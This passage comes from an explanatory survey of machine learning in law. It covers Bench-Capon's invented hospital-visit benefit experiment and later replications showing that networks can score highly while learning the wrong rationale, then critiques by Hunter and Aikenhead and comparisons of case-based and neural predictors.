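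PROLEXS went further by taking more specific conditions as inputs and giving the open-textured term as its output. This helps if the conditions are plain facts. For "good cause" in a late benefit claim, it is usually easy to establish whether the claimant was housebound, but the person entering the data would still have to decide whether a six-year-old could be expected to post the claim.

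## Could a network predict well for the wrong reasons?

A network's rationale is the set of conditions it relies on, and these may not be the conditions that decided its training cases. In a poorly understood area of law, nobody could say for certain whether a network had found the deciding conditions. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided this problem by inventing a welfare benefit. He wrote its rules, generated cases from them, and checked how much of the rules his networks had learned.

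### An invented benefit

The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant must meet six conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age (60 for a woman, 65 for a man).
2. The claimant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
5. The claimant has no more than £3,000 in capital.
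6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, or further if the patient is an out-patient.

Bench-Capon chose these to represent different kinds of legal condition. The third and fourth are plain yes/no questions. In the first, sex matters only for people between 60 and 65. The sixth has the same "exclusive or" pattern as the couples' benefit, because living near the hospital qualifies one claimant and disqualifies another.

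Twelve inputs covered all these facts, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to see whether they would cause problems. Half of the 2,400 training cases were eligible. The other 1,200 fell into six groups of 200, each designed to fail a different condition. The program filled in their remaining facts at random, so most of these cases failed other conditions as well.

Networks with one, two and three hidden layers scored 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 per cent on 2,000 new cases of the same kind. Bench-Capon thought this accuracy might be acceptable even for a legal application.

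He then tested single conditions. For age, he made cases that met the other five conditions and varied the claimant's age from 0 to 100, for men and for women. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and 65 for men. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it was close to 1 at nearly every age, so even young children would have qualified. Only the three-layer network distinguished claimants by age and sex, but it set the qualifying age far too low and put the difference between men and women at 15 years instead of five. All three networks treated the distance condition as always satisfied.

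### How four conditions can give 99 per cent

The networks could ignore two conditions and still score well because a case that fails one condition usually fails another. Suppose a program checks only whether the claimant is the patient's spouse. It correctly rejects the 200 cases designed to fail that condition. Bench-Capon assumed that half of the other 1,000 failing cases also fail it by chance, so the program rejects 700 of the 1,200.

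Each further condition rules out its own 200 cases and half of the others that remain. A program that applies k conditions correctly therefore misses (1,200 − 200k) / 2ᵏ failing cases and makes no mistakes on the eligible ones.

| Conditions applied | Failing cases missed | Accuracy on all 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 500 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 200 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 75 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 25 | 99.0% |

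With four conditions, the program misses only 25 of 2,400 cases, almost exactly matching the networks' performance. High accuracy was probably even easier to reach on the real data. Bench-Capon's halves imply that a failing case fails 3.5 conditions on average, and a later replication put the average at 4.1.

To check his explanation, Bench-Capon tested the same networks on cases where each ineligible applicant failed exactly one condition. Their accuracy fell to between 72 and 77 per cent. If half of the applicants were eligible, as in the training set, a program that applied four conditions perfectly would have scored 83 per cent, and one that applied three would have scored 75. The networks had probably learned some of the other four conditions imperfectly too.

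### Training on cases with one failure

Bench-Capon next trained new networks on 1,200 eligible cases and 1,200 that each failed a single condition. The three-layer network never got much above 80 per cent in training. The other two did well on both kinds of test.

| Hidden layers | First training set: original test | First training set: single-failure test | Single-failure training set: original test | Single-failure training set: single-failure test |
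|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.25% | 72.25% | 99.25% | 97.91% |
| 2 | 98.90% | 76.67% | 99.00% | 98.08% |
| 3 | 98.75% | 74.33% | did not converge | did not converge |

The rationale also improved. The difference between the qualifying ages for men and women was now the correct five years, and distance had opposite effects on in-patients and out-patients. But women qualified at 45 and men at 50, both 15 years too early, and the distance cut-off was about 40 miles instead of 50.

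A network can score 98 per cent on the harder test and still be wrong across a 15-year range of ages, because only a twelfth of the cases in such a set fail on age. If the ages in those cases are spread evenly, about a quarter of them fall within that range. That is about 2 per cent of the set, or roughly the network's entire error.

The scores on the original test barely changed when the rationale improved, so they could not be used to judge the rationale. The three-layer network from the first round scored lowest of the three networks, yet it was the only one that used age and sex. In both rounds, networks scored well on test cases that resembled their training cases, so a builder with real cases could not tell from the scores which kind of training set they had.

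Repairing the training set required already knowing the rules, because constructing a case that fails exactly one condition requires knowing all of them. Bench-Capon observed that this removes the appeal of a method that was supposed to need little skill or effort. The work starts to look like the cycle of testing and refining used to build rule-based systems.

### Turning the network round

Bench-Capon also tried to recover the rules by inverting the network. He trained it on the same data, with eligibility as the input and the 64 facts as the outputs. A fact with no connection to eligibility should have an output of about 0.5.

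Most of the relevant facts stood out. Being the patient's spouse had a value of 0.995, absence from the country 0.016 and capital 0.118. The five contributions ranged from 0.80 to 0.92, and age was 0.78. Sex, at 0.35, was closer to the middle than two of the irrelevant inputs, which Bench-Capon attributed to chance correlations. Distance and patient status were 0.56 and 0.41, close to the value for an irrelevant fact. Eligible people include in-patients' spouses who live nearby and out-patients' spouses who live far away, so neither fact shows a pattern by itself.

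The inverted network is useful for finding which facts matter, but it is weak evidence of how the original networks reached their outputs. Minimising squared error pushes each of its outputs towards the average for eligible people, so it mostly summarises the data. It gave age a high value even though two of the three original networks had made almost no use of it.

Knowing which facts matter is also not enough to work out the rule. Bench-Capon could plot the effect of capital and find something close to the right threshold. But where the rule combined facts, such as distance and patient status, he had no way to tell which facts to combine or how, and other published extraction techniques did not help. He thought networks might be more useful for testing a lawyer's hypothesis about the rules than for coming up with one.

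He also warned against expecting networks to succeed in law as they had in recognising speech or handwriting. In those fields the inputs are all of one kind and each contributes in much the same way, while a legal fact may matter only in combination with another. A legal decision also needs a justification, whereas in speech recognition a correct answer is usually enough.

### Would real claims make better training data?

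Aikenhead objected that the experiment did not test open texture because it used artificial cases and sharp rules. Bench-Capon had conceded that the problem only looks open-textured to someone who doesn't know the conditions. He reported broadly identical results when he blurred the thresholds. The more important limitation for his arithmetic is that he chose the distribution of failures himself.

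Bench-Capon considered whether real claims would look more like his second training set. People tend to claim a benefit only if they have some chance of getting it, so an unsuccessful claimant may well fail on only one or two conditions, and narrowly. A network trained on such claims might learn a fairly sound rationale. He did not consider this argument conclusive, because it assumes that claimants have some understanding of the rules.

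The assumption is reasonable for age but less so for contributions, since many people don't know their own record. Self-selection could also remove some failures from the data altogether. If nobody under 55 claims, the network has no younger claimants to learn from, so its output for a 30-year-old is a guess, though this does little harm unless a 30-year-old applies.

### The replications

Nearly three decades later, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated the experiment with modern software. They ran each version 50 times and added a much larger training set, in case the original networks had been trained on too few cases. They also measured accuracy on the age and distance conditions separately, using cases that met every other condition. The table gives their average results for networks with one hidden layer.

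| Training cases | Original test | Single-failure test | Age test | Distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, original kind | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400, single failure | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000, original kind | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000, single failure | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Half the cases in the distance test were eligible, so guessing would score about 50 per cent. Multiplying the original kind of training data by about twenty raised the score only to 64 per cent, while training on 2,400 single-failure cases raised it to 86. The choice of cases therefore mattered more than their number. Training on single-failure cases also lowered the smaller networks' scores on the original test by about three points, which had not happened in 1993. With 50,000 single-failure cases, the age cut-offs moved to the correct 60 and 65, so a shortage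 of data may explain why they were wrong by 15 years in the original.

Steging and colleagues also tried a simpler benefit with only the age and distance conditions and no irrelevant inputs. Networks of every size scored about 98 per cent or more on all the tests, whichever kind of training set they had, so they could clearly learn both conditions. This supports Bench-Capon's explanation that the other four conditions had made these two almost unnecessary, although removing the irrelevant inputs may also have helped.

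### Dutch tort law

The same team then used a real statute. Under articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch civil code, a person must repair damage caused by an unlawful act if the act can be imputed to them. An act is imputable if it results from their fault, or from a cause for which the law or common opinion makes them answerable. The duty to repair also applies only if the rule they broke was meant to protect against that kind of damage.

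The team expressed this law as five conditions on ten yes/no facts. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of facts, 112 create a duty to repair the damage. Steging and colleagues trained networks on 500 cases, which covered about 35 per cent of the combinations. The networks scored 98 to 99 per cent on an ordinary test in which half the cases involved a duty to repair the damage.

Steging and colleagues then tested imputability separately, using cases that met all the other conditions. When the act was not imputable, the correct output was 0, but the three-layer network's average output was 0.875. They concluded that the network was wrong in 87.5 per cent of these cases and had made little use of imputability.

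That figure does not quite fit their other results. A network with that error rate could score at most about 89 per cent on the imputability test, but they report 91.5. The reported score implies that the network was wrong in about two-thirds of the non-imputable cases. This is still a serious failure, because such a network would usually make people pay for damage that the law does not attribute to them.

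The ordinary test could hardly have revealed it, because only 16 of the 912 combinations with no duty to pay fail only the imputability condition. A program that applied the other four conditions perfectly and ignored imputability would score about 99.1 per cent.

In *Arguments, rules and cases in law* (2023), Steging, Renooij and colleagues, including Bench-Capon, released the code for generating both the welfare and the tort cases, so other researchers can run the same tests on new methods.

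### Do lists of important facts reveal the problem?

Researchers now have better tools than inverting a network. Two common ones, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input pushed a prediction towards "yes" or "no". In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied both to the welfare networks to see whether the tools would expose a faulty rationale.

They did so for the network trained on 2,400 cases of the original kind. SHAP left sex and patient status out of the 20 most influential inputs and rated distance about as influential as the irrelevant facts. For the network trained on 50,000 such cases, SHAP rated distance and patient status as highly influential. Someone reading that list would have had little reason to worry, but the network scored only 64 per cent on the distance test.

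A list of influential facts cannot show whether a network combines them correctly. For example, a network that predicted a favourable outcome for everyone who lived near the hospital would rely heavily on distance and still get the out-patients wrong.

### Explaining a few cases to the program

Možina, Žabkar and colleagues (2006), in *Argument Based Machine Learning Applied to Law*, found a way to bring in legal knowledge with less work. They applied CN2, a program that learns if-then rules from cases, to Bench-Capon's benefit and let an expert attach reasons to individual decisions. Suppose a bank gave Mrs Brown credit, and the expert's reason is that she is rich. The program must then learn at least one rule that covers her case and mentions her wealth, so a rule based only on her blond hair is not enough.

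CN2 first learned from 70 per cent of 2,400 cases without being given any reasons. It produced six rules that were 99 per cent accurate on the rest. Five were right or very nearly right, but the sixth refused the benefit to everyone over 89, and none of the six mentioned distance.

The team then searched for the case that the program most often got wrong in repeated trials on the training data. An expert explained the correct result in that case, for example that the hospital was too far away for an in-patient, and the program learned its rules again. After the expert had explained seven cases, the program made no more mistakes in these trials. The final rules got one of the 720 test cases wrong. They no longer included the mistaken rule about people over 89, and they included two distance rules of the right form, though with a cut-off of 735 instead of the 750 used in this version of the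 data.

This is a good result for only seven explanations. The expert did not have to state the whole law, and the program chose which cases needed explaining. Možina and colleagues contrast this with the very large effort of analysing cases for CATO. They also note that legal decisions usually come with some justification, so the reasons may already be in the case files.

The reasons also helped when the training data contained errors, as real benefit decisions often do. Možina and colleagues cite a British parliamentary committee that put the error rate for Disability Living Allowance at 50 per cent. When they replaced the outcomes of a fifth of the training cases with random ones, ordinary CN2 scored 88.7 per cent on test cases with correct outcomes, and the version that used explained cases scored 92.0 per cent.

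However, the final rules still ignored sex. They refused anyone under 60, so a man of 62 who met the other conditions would have received the benefit three years early. Every man between 60 and 65 in the training data also failed another condition, so the program could reject them all correctly without learning that men had to be 65. The search for misclassified cases could not reveal this mistake, because it did not cause any case to be misclassified.

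The ten combinations of two missed contributions were also hard for CN2, which approximated them with four rules. A neural network can represent the condition that at least four of the five contributions were paid more easily, because a single unit can give each contribution a weight of 1 and set the threshold at 3.5. Different learning methods therefore tend to miss different parts of the same law.

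### Repair when the data are poor

In 2023, Steging, Renooij and Verheij applied Bench-Capon's remedy to the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights (*Improving Rationales with Small, Inconsistent and Incomplete Data*). They used a model of the law that other researchers had built with legal experts. In this model, 32 yes/no factors determine five issues, and a violation requires all five. They generated 5,000 training cases from the model and scored the networks on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

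The first network scored 99.5 on an ordinary test, but only 93.1 and 94.9 on tests of the two most complicated issues. The team then trained a network on 5,000 cases in which every non-violation failed on a single issue. Its scores on those two issues rose to 98.3 and 99.1, and its ordinary score rose slightly too. The benefit was greatest with small training sets, and it persisted when facts were missing and when up to about 30 per cent of the facts were wrong.

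These results show that the remedy can still work with messy data, but the improved training cases came from the same model that defined the right answers. Steging and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who has such a model would get better predictions and explanations by using it directly.

Testing a network's rationale requires less knowledge than repairing it, because the tester doesn't need a complete set of rules. A lawyer could take a successful claim for the hospital benefit, change the claimant's age to 30 and see whether the prediction changes. This test would have immediately exposed the faulty rationales of two of the 1993 networks. However, it works only for conditions that the lawyer thinks to test.

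*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) uses generated cases with known answers to test language models. In its puzzles, one witness makes a statement and others accuse witnesses of lying. In the simplest version, each later witness accuses the one before, so the first statement stands if the number of witnesses is odd. Answering "yes" every time would score 52 per cent on these chains, and GPT-4o-mini scored 54. The stronger models also made mistakes, but all seven models tested date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

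Nobody has a list of the conditions that generated the outcomes of real judgments, so researchers have to ask lawyers instead. For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), an expert judged whether the passages that software had picked out as the basis for predicting human-rights decisions supported finding a violation, and whether they were sufficient to establish one. A team of four legal experts worked through twelve pilot decisions to agree on what counts as "support" before they settled the guidelines.

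## What did critics say about neural networks in law, and how good were the replies?

Hunter and Aikenhead, who both wanted legal neural networks to succeed, wrote the most detailed criticism of them. Hunter, who had defended legal expert systems against Moles, argued in several articles between 1994 and 2000 that networks could suit law but that their builders had used them badly. Aikenhead reached a similar view in 1996, with more attention to legal theory. Each thanked the other for comments on his work, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two independent critics.

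Hunter gave law firms seven lessons:

1. Neural networks classify cases.
2. They cannot explain their conclusions.
3. Train them on many cases.
4. Do not use hypothetical cases.
5. Avoid doctrinal cases, meaning the appeal decisions that lawyers cite as authorities.
6. Be careful with contradictory cases.
7. Choose carefully which features of a case to record.

### Too few cases

Training data must include many cases with a given fact before a network can learn whether that fact matters. Suppose claimants win half of all cases, and a particular fact appears in two of the 100 training cases. If both claimants won, the fact may have helped them, but two wins out of two would happen by chance a quarter of the time. In a set of 1,000 cases, the fact would appear about 20 times, and 20 wins out of 20 would almost never happen by chance.

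Aikenhead notes that much of the law goes unreported and that some situations have never come before a court. Philipps had argued that ten training examples could be enough if they were "prototypical". Aikenhead accepts this for the simple rules in Philipps's own network but doubts it would work for open-textured concepts. He is probably right, because choosing a typical example of "good cause" requires a view on what good cause is.

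Every statistical method needs enough cases, but the shortage was partly specific to the 1990s, and larger collections of decisions could ease it.

### Invented cases

Hunter imagines a network that predicts whether a driver will lose her licence. Its two inputs record whether she was driving and whether she was drunk. The builder trains it on two typical cases, a drunk driver who lost her licence and a sober driver who kept hers. The network will learn to give the expected answers, but the builder could have written the rule "if drunk and driving, then licence lost" in one line. A program using that rule could also show the user how it reached its answer.

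The network may even do worse than the rule. Both training cases involve someone driving, so nothing in them shows that driving matters. A single unit could fit both with a weight of 4 for being drunk, a weight of −1 for driving and a threshold of 1. The total is 3 for the drunk driver, −1 for the sober driver and 4 for a drunk pedestrian, so the unit would predict that the pedestrian loses her licence too.

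Hunter has the same objection to invented cases, because builders generate them from a rule and the network then imitates that rule. He thinks the objection holds whether the invented cases replace real ones or only supplement them. Aikenhead is milder, saying that a network trained on invented cases combines the law with an expert's beliefs, which may be acceptable for some purposes. He adds that programs like HYPO also depend on expert opinion, since an expert chooses their cases and factors.

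The PROLEXS team had a good reply, which was that invented cases can capture an expert's practical knowledge. A tenancy lawyer who cannot put a number on a tenant's illness may still be able to say who should win each of 50 made-up disputes. Those answers do not come from a written rule, and a network trained on them might learn a pattern the lawyer could not have stated. Hunter's objection therefore applies to cases that a program generates from a rule, but not to cases that an expert judges one by one. However, the network would still be predicting the lawyer's answers, which may differ from what the courts would decide.

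Hunter also lists Bench-Capon's 1993 experiment among the systems that relied on invented cases. The criticism is misplaced here, because Bench-Capon had to write the rules himself to check what his networks had learned.

### Leading cases

Hobson and Slee's theft network learned partly from leading cases. Hunter objects that leading cases are exceptional, so statistics drawn from them are a poor guide to ordinary cases. He calls this mistake "appellate-court-itus", a term he takes from Jerome Frank, an American judge and legal realist.

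In *Near Knowledge*, Hunter (2000) distinguishes landmark cases, which remake an area of law, from leading cases, which restate or adjust it, and commonplace cases, which just apply it. One of his landmark cases is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that racial segregation in public schools was unconstitutional. In *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning*, Zeleznikow (2023) explains that the Court's 1896 decision in *Plessy v. Ferguson* had allowed segregation if the separate facilities were equal. In *Brown* the Court relied on sociological evidence that segregated schools could never be equal.

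A network trained on disputes from the years between might have had inputs for the quality of each school's buildings and teachers. No weighting of those inputs could have predicted *Brown*, and after the decision they no longer mattered. Adding *Brown* to the training set would have changed little, because it would have counted as one case among many.

Hunter makes this argument about programs that learn decision trees, but it applies equally to networks and nearest-neighbour methods. He concludes that induction is suspect as a general model of legal reasoning, since almost any area of law could produce a landmark case. The argument is weaker against forecasting, because landmark cases are rare and statistical methods have occasionally predicted one. Reed Lawlor, for example, used a separate formula for each judge and anticipated the overruling in *Gideon*. A builder can also discard the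 old cases after a landmark, though that brings back the shortage of data.

Hunter's solution is to train on commonplace cases, which depend on a fairly stable set of facts. He contrasts Tyree's eight lost-property cases with the work of Jorgen Karpf, who used many real administrative decisions to build two rule-learning programs. One assessed whether employees were wage-earners, who were entitled to benefits such as holiday pay, and the other whether a disease was work-related. Hunter treats Karpf's results as evidence for this advice. The advice is sensible, but the results are weak evidence for it because, as Hunter himself says, Karpf gave too little technical detail for anyone to assess the systems properly.

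The builders of Split Up, the Australian program on dividing property after divorce, later followed the same advice. Zeleznikow, one of them, says they had access to 400 family law cases, of which 103 concerned only property. Three people read those 103 judgments and recorded 94 variables for each. The cases were of the right kind, but they barely outnumbered the variables.

### Conflicting authorities

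Training a neural network averages the results of conflicting cases. Philipps regarded this as an advantage, writing that the resulting solution "cannot be totally unjust". Aikenhead replied that if the rules on both sides are unjust, a compromise between them may be unjust too. Courts also do not always compromise. In *The Queen v. Watson; Ex parte Armstrong* (1976), the High Court of Australia faced conflicting lines of authority on judicial bias and rejected one of them completely.

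How much this matters depends on what the output represents. If 1 means a win and 0 a loss, an output of 0.5 is a reasonable statement of the odds. Philipps's car-accident network, however, predicted the share of the damage a driver would have to pay. If half the courts make a certain driver pay everything and the other half make the driver pay nothing, the network will predict 50 per cent, which no court ordered. A program that listed the likely awards and their chances would avoid this, so the objection applies to averaging amounts, not to statistics in general.

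A ruling like *Watson* causes a problem that is harder to fix. Suppose nine old cases with the same facts were decided one way, coded as 0, and the High Court then rejects that line of authority in a tenth, coded as 1. Training pushes the output for those facts towards 0.1, although a lawyer would now expect the new result nearly every time. Any method that counts all cases equally has this problem until someone removes the old cases or gives them less weight.

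Hunter proposes to avoid most conflicts between authorities by leaving appeal decisions out of the training set, and to handle disagreements between trial judges by recording the judges' names. In his later article, he says that decision-tree programs have more trouble with conflict, because they cannot classify two cases with identical recorded facts and different outcomes. The builder has to drop one case as wrongly decided or add a feature that separates the two, such as the date. Hunter considers the date a poor reason for distinguishing two disputes. That is true in legal argument, but a forecaster needs the date if the law changed between the two decisions.

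Aikenhead raises a practical difficulty with cleaning the training set. If two cases differ in several facts as well as in their results, it is unclear whether they conflict or whether one of the factual differences explains the different results. He saw some promise in ECHO, a program by the philosopher Paul Thagard that accepts one of two competing theories and rejects the other instead of averaging them. But someone has to specify what the theories are, which evidence each explains and where the evidence contradicts them, and the lawyers in *Watson* would have been arguing mostly about those judgements.

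### What counts as alike

Aikenhead argues that the designer of a network has already done a key part of the legal work by choosing which facts to compare and how generally to describe them. For a late benefit claim, the designer might record that the claimant lived with another person, with a child or with a six-year-old. Each description makes a different set of past claims look similar.

An example in Hunter's *Near Knowledge* shows how much the coding can affect the result, though he does not use it to make this point. He took seven real divorce cases and simplified them for a program that learns decision trees. He coded the result as an equal split if the wife received between 45 and 60 per cent of the property. The program produced the rule that a couple with substantial assets and a working wife split their property equally, whether or not they have children. Hunter suggests that the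 rule helps expose a possible injustice, because readers can ask whether judges should ignore the children.

Only two of the seven cases support that rule. The wife received 55 per cent in one, where the couple had two children, and 50 per cent in the other, where they had none. The judges may well have taken the children into account, but the coding would not show it. Hunter warns that simplification can introduce such errors but considers the bias in his example minor.

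Designers can reply that networks tolerate irrelevant inputs, so they need not keep the list of facts narrow. Training may then give weight to a fact that no judgment mentions. Aikenhead observes that whether a lawyer sees this as a discovery or a technical fault will depend on the lawyer's theory of law. Critical legal scholars, who doubt that published reasons fully explain decisions, might take it seriously. The chance correlations in Bench-Capon's experiment are a reason for caution.

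Aikenhead prefers the approach of SCALIR, a document-search program by Daniel Rose and Richard Belew. SCALIR linked cases through small details, such as the words they contained, the cases they cited and how often users retrieved them together. It could find a relevant copyright case that did not contain the search term. This approach relied less on a designer's list of legal concepts, but Aikenhead concedes that someone must still decide how indirect a link can be before two cases stop counting as similar. SCALIR also adjusted its links as people used it. That is harmless in a search tool, but Aikenhead finds it "slightly bizarre" for a program that gives legal opinions to revise its representation of the law whenever someone consults it.

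The objection applies to FINDER, HYPO and every other program that compares cases through a list someone drew up beforehand.

### Vague terms

David Warner claimed that neural networks could resolve open texture, which he equated with randomness. Aikenhead points out that if open texture were random, neither lawyers nor programs would have much hope of resolving it. Courts settle vague terms by analogy with past cases, and a judge may consider only some factors and use them only in some ways. The results can be hard to predict without being random.

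Aikenhead's main complaint was that the networks classified whole areas of law instead of resolving the vague terms. This is a fair criticism of Hobson and Slee's system and of Bench-Capon's, but not of PROLEXS. A more lasting difficulty is that a court may decide the next case on a consideration that nobody has raised before. Aikenhead describes this as adding a new input. A trained network has no weight for an input it has never had, whereas a lawyer can at least argue about the new consideration.

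### Explaining a result and justifying it

Hunter calls neural networks "the quintessential black box". Users can see the facts that go in and the prediction that comes out, but no lawyer can read the weights in between as reasons. He adds that a network gives one result for each set of facts, while an advocate wants analogies and the most relevant cases on both sides.

Aikenhead distinguishes explanation from justification, which can be confused in this complaint. Explaining a result means showing how it came about, while justifying it means showing why the law supports it. He imagines a human expert who, when asked to explain a conclusion, might first say that it just came to them, then that certain factors were present, and finally that those factors have always led to this result. A network with suitable software could provide much the same information, and Aikenhead sees no need for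 a more detailed explanation.

That standard is rather low, because the factors experts mention may not be the ones that influenced them. A network is easier to examine, since anyone can inspect its weights, change an input and run it again. How it reached a result is therefore a technical question that better tools can help answer.

Justification is harder. "These factors led to this result before" may satisfy someone who thinks consistency with past decisions is enough, but it will not satisfy anyone who wants to know why those factors should matter. Every method whose only evidence is the outcomes of earlier cases has this problem, including decision trees that a lawyer can easily read.

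Aikenhead rejects the related objection that networks cannot apply norms. He replies that they work by treating like cases alike, which is itself a norm. But a judge who applies that norm also has to defend the choice of which similarities count.

### Four proposed remedies

The first proposal was to extract written rules from the trained network. If the extraction is accurate, the rules explain how the network behaves, and a lawyer who knows the area can check them. In 1996 Hunter considered the technique flawed and in any case not ready for commercial use.

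Even accurate rules of this kind do not justify a decision. Bench-Capon's point that judges may ignore generalisations from past cases also applies to rules from a learning program. Each judge has to make the generalisation afresh, and Bench-Capon thinks this helps to explain why advocates present past decisions to a court instead of the rule they want it to adopt. He would therefore show users the cases behind each extracted rule, and with those cases the rule could be the start of an argument.

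A list of the inputs that counted for and against a result gives the user less information than a rule does, even with the percentages Warner suggested adding to show each input's contribution. A lawyer might learn that violence accounted for most of a predicted bail refusal, but not whether violence would have been enough by itself.

Showing the user the training cases is practical when there are only six, as with Philipps's tribe, but not when there are thousands. A program could pick out the few most similar cases for a lawyer to cite in justifying the result. But the network's output would not be based on those cases in particular, so it would be misleading to present them as an explanation of it.

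The fourth remedy was to have a second system generate an argument for the network's result. Aikenhead knew of only theoretical work on this in 1996, and Split Up put the idea into practice. Its builders used the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a warrant is the reason the data support the claim, and a backing, such as a statute or precedent, supports the warrant. If the program predicts that the wife will receive 60 per cent of the property, the data might be that she will care for the children, the warrant that a parent with greater future needs should receive more, and the backing a section of the family law statute.

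Zeleznikow says that these explanations are independent of the method that produced the conclusion. In Aikenhead's terms they are justifications, and they would read the same if the network had reached 60 per cent through an accidental correlation. They can still be useful, because a court judges an argument on its legal merits and not by how the lawyer came to think of it. But users may mistake a good argument for evidence that the number is reliable.

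A second system can also check a network's results. Some of the 1993 networks would have granted the hospital benefit to a ten-year-old, and a system containing the rules could not have produced an argument for doing so. But a system with all the rules could decide the claim without a network. The combination makes more sense where the law specifies which matters are relevant but not how to combine them, as in Zeleznikow's example of English criminal sentencing in the 1980s and 1990s. In such areas the argument can show why one side should receive more, but the same data, warrant and backing would usually support 55 or 65 per cent as well as 60.

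### Predicting what judges do

Hunter himself proposed no longer requiring justifications from networks. He took his theory from the American legal realists, who thought that legal rules predicted decisions badly and that judges often failed to state their actual motives. A law firm advising a client needs to know how judges actually decide, so a purely descriptive model is enough. Later research, such as Nagel's on judges' attitudes, gave the realist view some statistical support. Socio-legal scholars also found that the lower courts follow their own patterns, which often differ from the official legal position.

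Hunter would therefore build networks for the lowest courts, in areas with many similar cases, such as car accidents, divorces and injuries at work. He would also choose inputs for their predictive value. To predict death sentences, he would consider recording the race of the defendant and the victim as well as the factors that judges mention. If race improved the forecast, that would be useful evidence of bias in the courts, but race would not justify a sentence.

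He expected such programs to give a quick first estimate of a client's chances, particularly in firms with many junior lawyers who lacked an experienced lawyer's intuition. Lawyers could also change one fact at a time. If the prediction changed, that fact might well decide the case, and they could research it and supply the legal argument themselves. This is a good division of labour, but it works only if the network has learned the right conditions. A lawyer who varied the claimant's age in some of the 1993 networks would have wrongly concluded that age hardly mattered.

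Lex Machina, an American company founded in 2010, came close to what Hunter had in mind, although it used a simpler statistical method than a neural network. According to Zeleznikow, it predicted the outcomes of intellectual property lawsuits from the judge, the parties, their lawyers and the district, and ignored the merits. The judge's identity contributed most to its accuracy, which was 64 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the more common outcome occurred. The program could not explain its predictions in legal terms.

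Hunter's appeal to realism also makes his choice of courts harder to defend. In *Near Knowledge*, he recommends lower-court cases because judges decide them on simple grounds that a builder can record. But in 1996 he quotes a passage in which Jerome Frank says that trial findings depend on elusive factors, including prejudices that judges and jurors may not know they have. If Frank is right, these courts' records will lack some of the most important inputs. Using the judge's name as an input can capture a consistent prejudice, but not a reaction to one particular witness.

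## Which method predicted better, and could the two be combined?

Hardly anyone tested a hand-built predictor and a learned one on the same cases. Research groups worked in different areas of law, chose their own facts to record and reported accuracy on their own collections. A method's accuracy on Dutch tenancy disputes does not show how well it would predict English theft cases. HYPO and CATO could not be tested this way because they did not predict which side would win. The closest comparisons come from construction disputes and trade secrets, and only the trade-secret work used much hand-coded legal knowledge.

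### Ten right against eight

Arditi, Oksay and Tokdemir (1998), in *Predicting the outcome of construction litigation using neural networks*, hoped that owners and contractors would settle more often if they knew their chances in court. They trained a network on disputes over issues such as changes to the work and unexpected site conditions. The data came from cases filed in the Illinois appeal courts over 12 years, so they included only disputes that had been appealed. The network predicted 67 per cent of its test cases correctly.

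A second program used case-based reasoning, which predicts from the most similar stored cases, much as a nearest-neighbour method does. *Using case-based reasoning to predict the outcome of construction litigation* (1999) describes each case by 43 features and an outcome, and reports a prediction rate of 83 per cent.

Arditi and Tokdemir (1999) compared the two programs' results in *Comparison of case-based reasoning and artificial neural networks*. Both programs had learned from the same 102 Illinois cases and were tested on 12 others. The case-based program predicted ten correctly and the network eight.

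| Program | Correct out of 12 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based reasoning | 10 | 83% | 52–98% |
| Neural network | 8 | 67% | 35–90% |

The interval is the range of true accuracies reasonably compatible with the score. The two ranges overlap so much that the test cannot show which method is better. Looking only at the disputes on which the programs disagreed does not help. In the scenario most favorable to case-based reasoning, there were two such disputes and it got both right. Even if the programs were equally good, two disagreements would both favor the same program half the time. The researchers would have needed about 100 test cases for each program to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

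A network might plausibly do worse here because 102 cases are very few for setting its weights. With 43 inputs and ten hidden units, it would have 430 weights between its first two layers. But 12 test cases are too few to confirm that explanation either.

Arditi and Tokdemir also preferred case-based reasoning on practical grounds. They found it easier to update, better at explaining its results, and better at handling missing data and large numbers of features. These points are more persuasive than the scores. A developer can add a new decision to a stored collection without retraining, and can show the user the cases behind a prediction. However, both programs predicted from coded cases, and neither contained a written account of construction law, so even a large difference in accuracy between them would have been weak evidence about systems like the British Nationality Act program.

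Later models scored higher on Illinois cases. *Effect of Ruling Decision on the Outcome of Construction Litigation Cases* (2023) reports just under 90 per cent for boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A model that selected the most useful features and combined several classifiers reached 91 per cent. Even that rate lies well inside the interval for the case-based program, so these two rates and the earlier 83 and 67 per cent do not form a clear ranking, although the article compares them as if they did.

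### Issue-based prediction

The trade-secret comparison is better because it tested a hand-written model of the law against learning programs that used the same coded cases. That model was part of issue-based prediction (IBP), which Brüninghaus and Ashley (2003) built on CATO's factors.

They began with a small model of what a plaintiff has to establish:

```
plaintiff wins                   if   the information is a trade secret
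                                 and  the defendant misappropriated it

information is a trade secret    if   it is valuable
                                 and  the plaintiff tried to keep it secret

defendant misappropriated it     if   the defendant used improper means
                                 or   the defendant used the information
                                      in breach of a confidential relationship
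```

Brüninghaus and Ashley call this a weak model. It connects the issues to one another and lists the factors relevant to each, but it has no rule for deciding an issue when those factors conflict. For that, the program turns to past cases:

1. It sorts the factors in the new case by issue and ignores any issue that no factor bears on.
2. If every factor on an issue favours the same side, that side wins the issue.
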